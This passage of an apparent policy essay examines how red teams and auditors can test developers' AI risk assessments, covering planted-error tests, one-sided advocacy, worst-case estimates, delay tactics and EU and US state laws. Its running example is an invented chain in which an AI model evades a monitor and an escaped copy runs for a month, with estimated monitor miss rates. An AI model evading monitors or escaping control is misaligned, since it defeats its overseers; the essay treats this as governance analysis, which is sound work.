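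Deleting a pathway is probably the most valuable of these tests, because it shows whether the team notices that something is missing. Someone also has to keep the doctored copy away from anyone who might act on it.

Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of d. If the team finds four, d is about 0.4, but the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.74. With p at 0.4, the chance of a flaw after an otherwise clean review could be from 15% to 37%. If similar teams find 40 of 100 planted errors over several years, that range narrows to between 25% and 32%.

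The method can also show how restricted access affects a team's ability to find errors. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. An organiser could give one team only the report and another team the drill records as well, then compare how many planted errors each one finds.

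A planted-error test will still tend to overestimate d for the most important flaws, because whoever plants the errors has to think of them first. For example, an organiser who had never heard of Anthropic's feedback platforms could not have planted the error of leaving them out of Anthropic's February 2026 report.

### When the challengers had orders to argue one side

Now suppose officials told the team to argue that a particular danger is real, and the team produces a strong case. The minister had put the chance that the danger is real at 10%. A skilled team might produce a strong case 90% of the time when such a claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, since a hard question usually has some evidence on both sides.

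Of 100 such claims, ten are true and lead to nine strong cases, and the other 90 are false and lead to 54. Only nine of the 63 strong cases are for true claims, so a strong case should raise the minister's estimate from 10% to about 14%. If the team had been free to reach any conclusion, and had made a strong case for only 10% of false claims, the same case would have raised her estimate to 50%.

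She would learn more if the team failed. A one-sided team fails to make a strong case for 37 of the claims, one of the ten true ones and 36 of the 90 false ones, so a failure should lower her estimate to one in 37, or 2.7%. But a team with a weak case will usually hand it in anyway and call it strong, so someone else should grade it against a standard that the organiser sets before the team starts work.

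The 60% figure matters most here. An organiser can estimate it by giving the team several claims she knows are false, without telling them so, and counting how many of the resulting cases the graders call strong.

All of this applies to a minister who hears only that the case is strong. If she can check the evidence, she should base her estimate on that instead. A log showing that the monitor was off for a month is just as informative when an advocate finds it as when anyone else does. Once she has raised her estimate because of the log, she shouldn't raise it again because the advocate's case was impressive, since the log is part of what made the case impressive.

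### Worst cases and best estimates

A challenger may also be estimating something different from the developer. The developer's 2% for the invented chain is a best estimate. Suppose a red team instead gives each step a high estimate, one it thinks has only a one-in-ten chance of being too low. If those estimates are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, their product is about 27%.

If the errors in the four steps are independent, the chance that all four values are too low is one in 10,000. The 27% is therefore far more extreme than any of the four values used to calculate it. It would be less extreme if a single cause, such as a careless security team, could raise the true values of several steps at once.

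The worst case helps an engineer decide how strong to make a safeguard, while the best estimate helps a minister compare this danger with others competing for the same money. If a report gives 27% without labeling it as the worst case or the best estimate, the minister may move funds away from a more likely harm. Gary Hart raised a similar concern about Team B's worst-case analysis.

A red team's worst case shouldn't be averaged with the other side's best estimate, because the two figures measure different things. A red team that submits a worst case should also submit its best estimate. If both best estimates are 2%, the two sides agree on how likely the harm is.

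### Doubt as a way to delay

Some people commission a challenge to delay a decision. Tobacco companies spent decades paying for research and publicity that questioned whether smoking caused cancer, and they only needed the answer to seem uncertain. An AI developer that dislikes a proposed rule could likewise keep sponsoring critiques of the threat model behind it. Each critique might be competent and raise a fair question, so checking its quality would not reveal the attempt to delay.

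The minister can ask whether any plausible answer would change her decision. Suppose a harm would cost $5 billion, its probability is 2% a year, and a safeguard that costs $10 million a year would halve that probability. The safeguard prevents an expected $50 million of damage a year. If a critic persuades her that the true probability is 1%, it still prevents an expected $25 million. The safeguard stops being worthwhile only if the probability is below 0.4%, so a critique that couldn't push the estimate that low is no reason to wait. At the original 2% estimate, each six months of waiting would cost an expected $20 million, net of the $5 million saved on the safeguard.

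The same tactic works for someone who wants to stop a product, because nobody can answer every objection to a release. In both cases it helps to set the date of the minister's decision before the challenge starts, and to agree on what she will do if the question is still open by then.

### What the laws and codes require

Threat models now reach governments through several laws and codes. Most of these laws and codes require developers to describe their risk assessments, and some bring in outsiders, though whether the outsiders check the model, the paperwork or the argument varies. Suppose the company in the invented chain promises in its safety framework to run a drill against its monitor before each release and to have a committee discuss the result. An auditor finds the drill record and the committee's minutes and reports full compliance, but the 2% estimate is still wrong because the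 drill used only clumsy attempts.

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

Of the arrangements described here, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the most detailed threat models. Developers must set out the pathways to each major harm and estimate its probability and severity, though the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". They must then add a safety margin for uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This keeps caution separate from the estimate, unless someone has already built a worst case into the estimate, which would count the caution twice.

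Before releasing a model, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are a very good place for a challenger to start. The report must also include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more.

The code requires qualified outsiders to test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the developer searched and found nobody suitable. It does not require them to attack the developer's written argument. Charnock and colleagues add that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

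Developers must also arrange "assurance" for their boards that their risk processes are adequate, with outside help where appropriate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that part of the code and provides a checklist. The assurance covers the process, so a board could receive it and still have a poor estimate.

The AI Office can challenge the argument itself. It receives the developer's report with no redactions except those that national security laws require. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first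 requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it probably can't examine every pathway in every report.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also disclose the results and any involvement of outside evaluators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), but a developer that used none can say so. A California State Assembly committee observed that the bill set no particular standards and simply required developers to explain whether and how they assess these risks.

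A draft from mid-2025 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require any audits. According to another California State Assembly analysis, the audits in the draft would have covered only whether developers followed their own protocols.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* similarly requires developers to describe in detail how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that enforcement begins in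 January 2027.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are annual and begin in 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions.

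The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the section of the act on safety frameworks, and must assess the developer's internal controls. This is mainly a compliance check, but it could involve the risk argument in two ways. The same section prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might have to consider whether "very low" was a reasonable description of the evidence. The section also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer commits in its framework to having an outside team attack the risk argument before each release, the auditor has to check that this happened.

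Another part of the act may support a deeper audit. It lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal law if that law requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". This wording seems to describe a check on the assessment itself. Until regulators or courts interpret the act, developers and auditors can reasonably disagree about how deep an audit must go.

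**Government institutes.** Britain's AI Security Institute says its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI systems are. It designs and runs tests for dangerous capabilities, sometimes before a model is released. These tests can correct a step in a threat model, as a better drill corrected step three of the invented chain. The institute's mission does not require it to challenge a developer's written argument.

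| Arrangement | What outsiders do | Must anyone challenge the risk argument? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Test the model, with exceptions | No, but the AI Office can |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing compulsory | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing compulsory | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audit compliance every year from 2028 | Not explicitly |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models | No |

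A legislature could close much of this gap by adding one sentence that requires each framework to name who will challenge the risk argument, when they will do it and who must reply. Under a law like the one in Illinois, the auditor would then have something specific to check.

### What the decision-maker should receive

The results of a challenge have to reach the person who decides, in a form she can use. After the Team B affair, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that intelligence estimates openly express differences of judgement and show the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind each one. It also wanted estimates to highlight significant changes from earlier ones, including changed probabilities and findings that made an old estimate false.

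A file for the invented chain could fit on one page, with the evidence attached:

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | The company's best estimate is a 2% chance that an escaped copy runs for a month in the coming year. |
| Attack on step three | The monitor misses 60% of careful attempts, not 20%. |
| Reply | The company agrees and changes step three to 0.6. |
| Attack on the list of pathways | An employee could steal the file. The red team puts this at 3%. |
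| Reply | The company adds the pathway at 1%, because two people must approve access to the file. |
| Attack on step four, labelled as a high case | The company might notice an escape only one time in three, which would make step four 0.7. |
| Reply | The company keeps 0.5 for now and will count the alerts from past drills by 1 March. |
| Revised estimate | The company's best estimate is now 6.9%. |
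| Remaining dissent | The red team's best estimate is 8.8% and its high case is 11.1%. |
| Dated prediction | Will an improved monitor miss fewer than ten of 50 careful attempts in a drill by 30 June? The company gives this 80% and the red team 40%. |

The executive can see at once that every revised figure is above the company's 5% limit for release. The argument about the employee matters only for how much to spend on guarding the file.

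The red team should write the entry on remaining dissent, since the company has an interest in understating it. The file should also state what the challengers couldn't see and, if anyone has tested them with planted errors, how many they found. Without that information, readers can't tell whether an empty list of attacks reflects a sound threat model or a weak review.

The Senate committee also wrote that policymakers must "define the questions, not the answers". Here, that means the executive chooses the harm, the period and the limit before the challenge begins, and then does not interfere with the figures.

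The predictions make it possible to check later which side judged better. If the improved monitor misses only six attempts in June, the company's Brier score on that question is 0.04 and the red team's is 0.36. If it misses 20, the scores are 0.64 and 0.16. One question proves little, but a company that reports every three to six months, with ten predictions each time, would have 20 to 40 results a year.

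The EU code already requires something similar. Developers must estimate when they will have a model at the next level of risk, and must explain their assumptions. When they set a safety margin, they must also consider the limits of their risk assessments, and the code gives "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. A developer can't know that accuracy unless it has kept its old predictions and scored them. If its monitors have usually missed twice as many attempts as it forecast, it should allow for this in the next margin.
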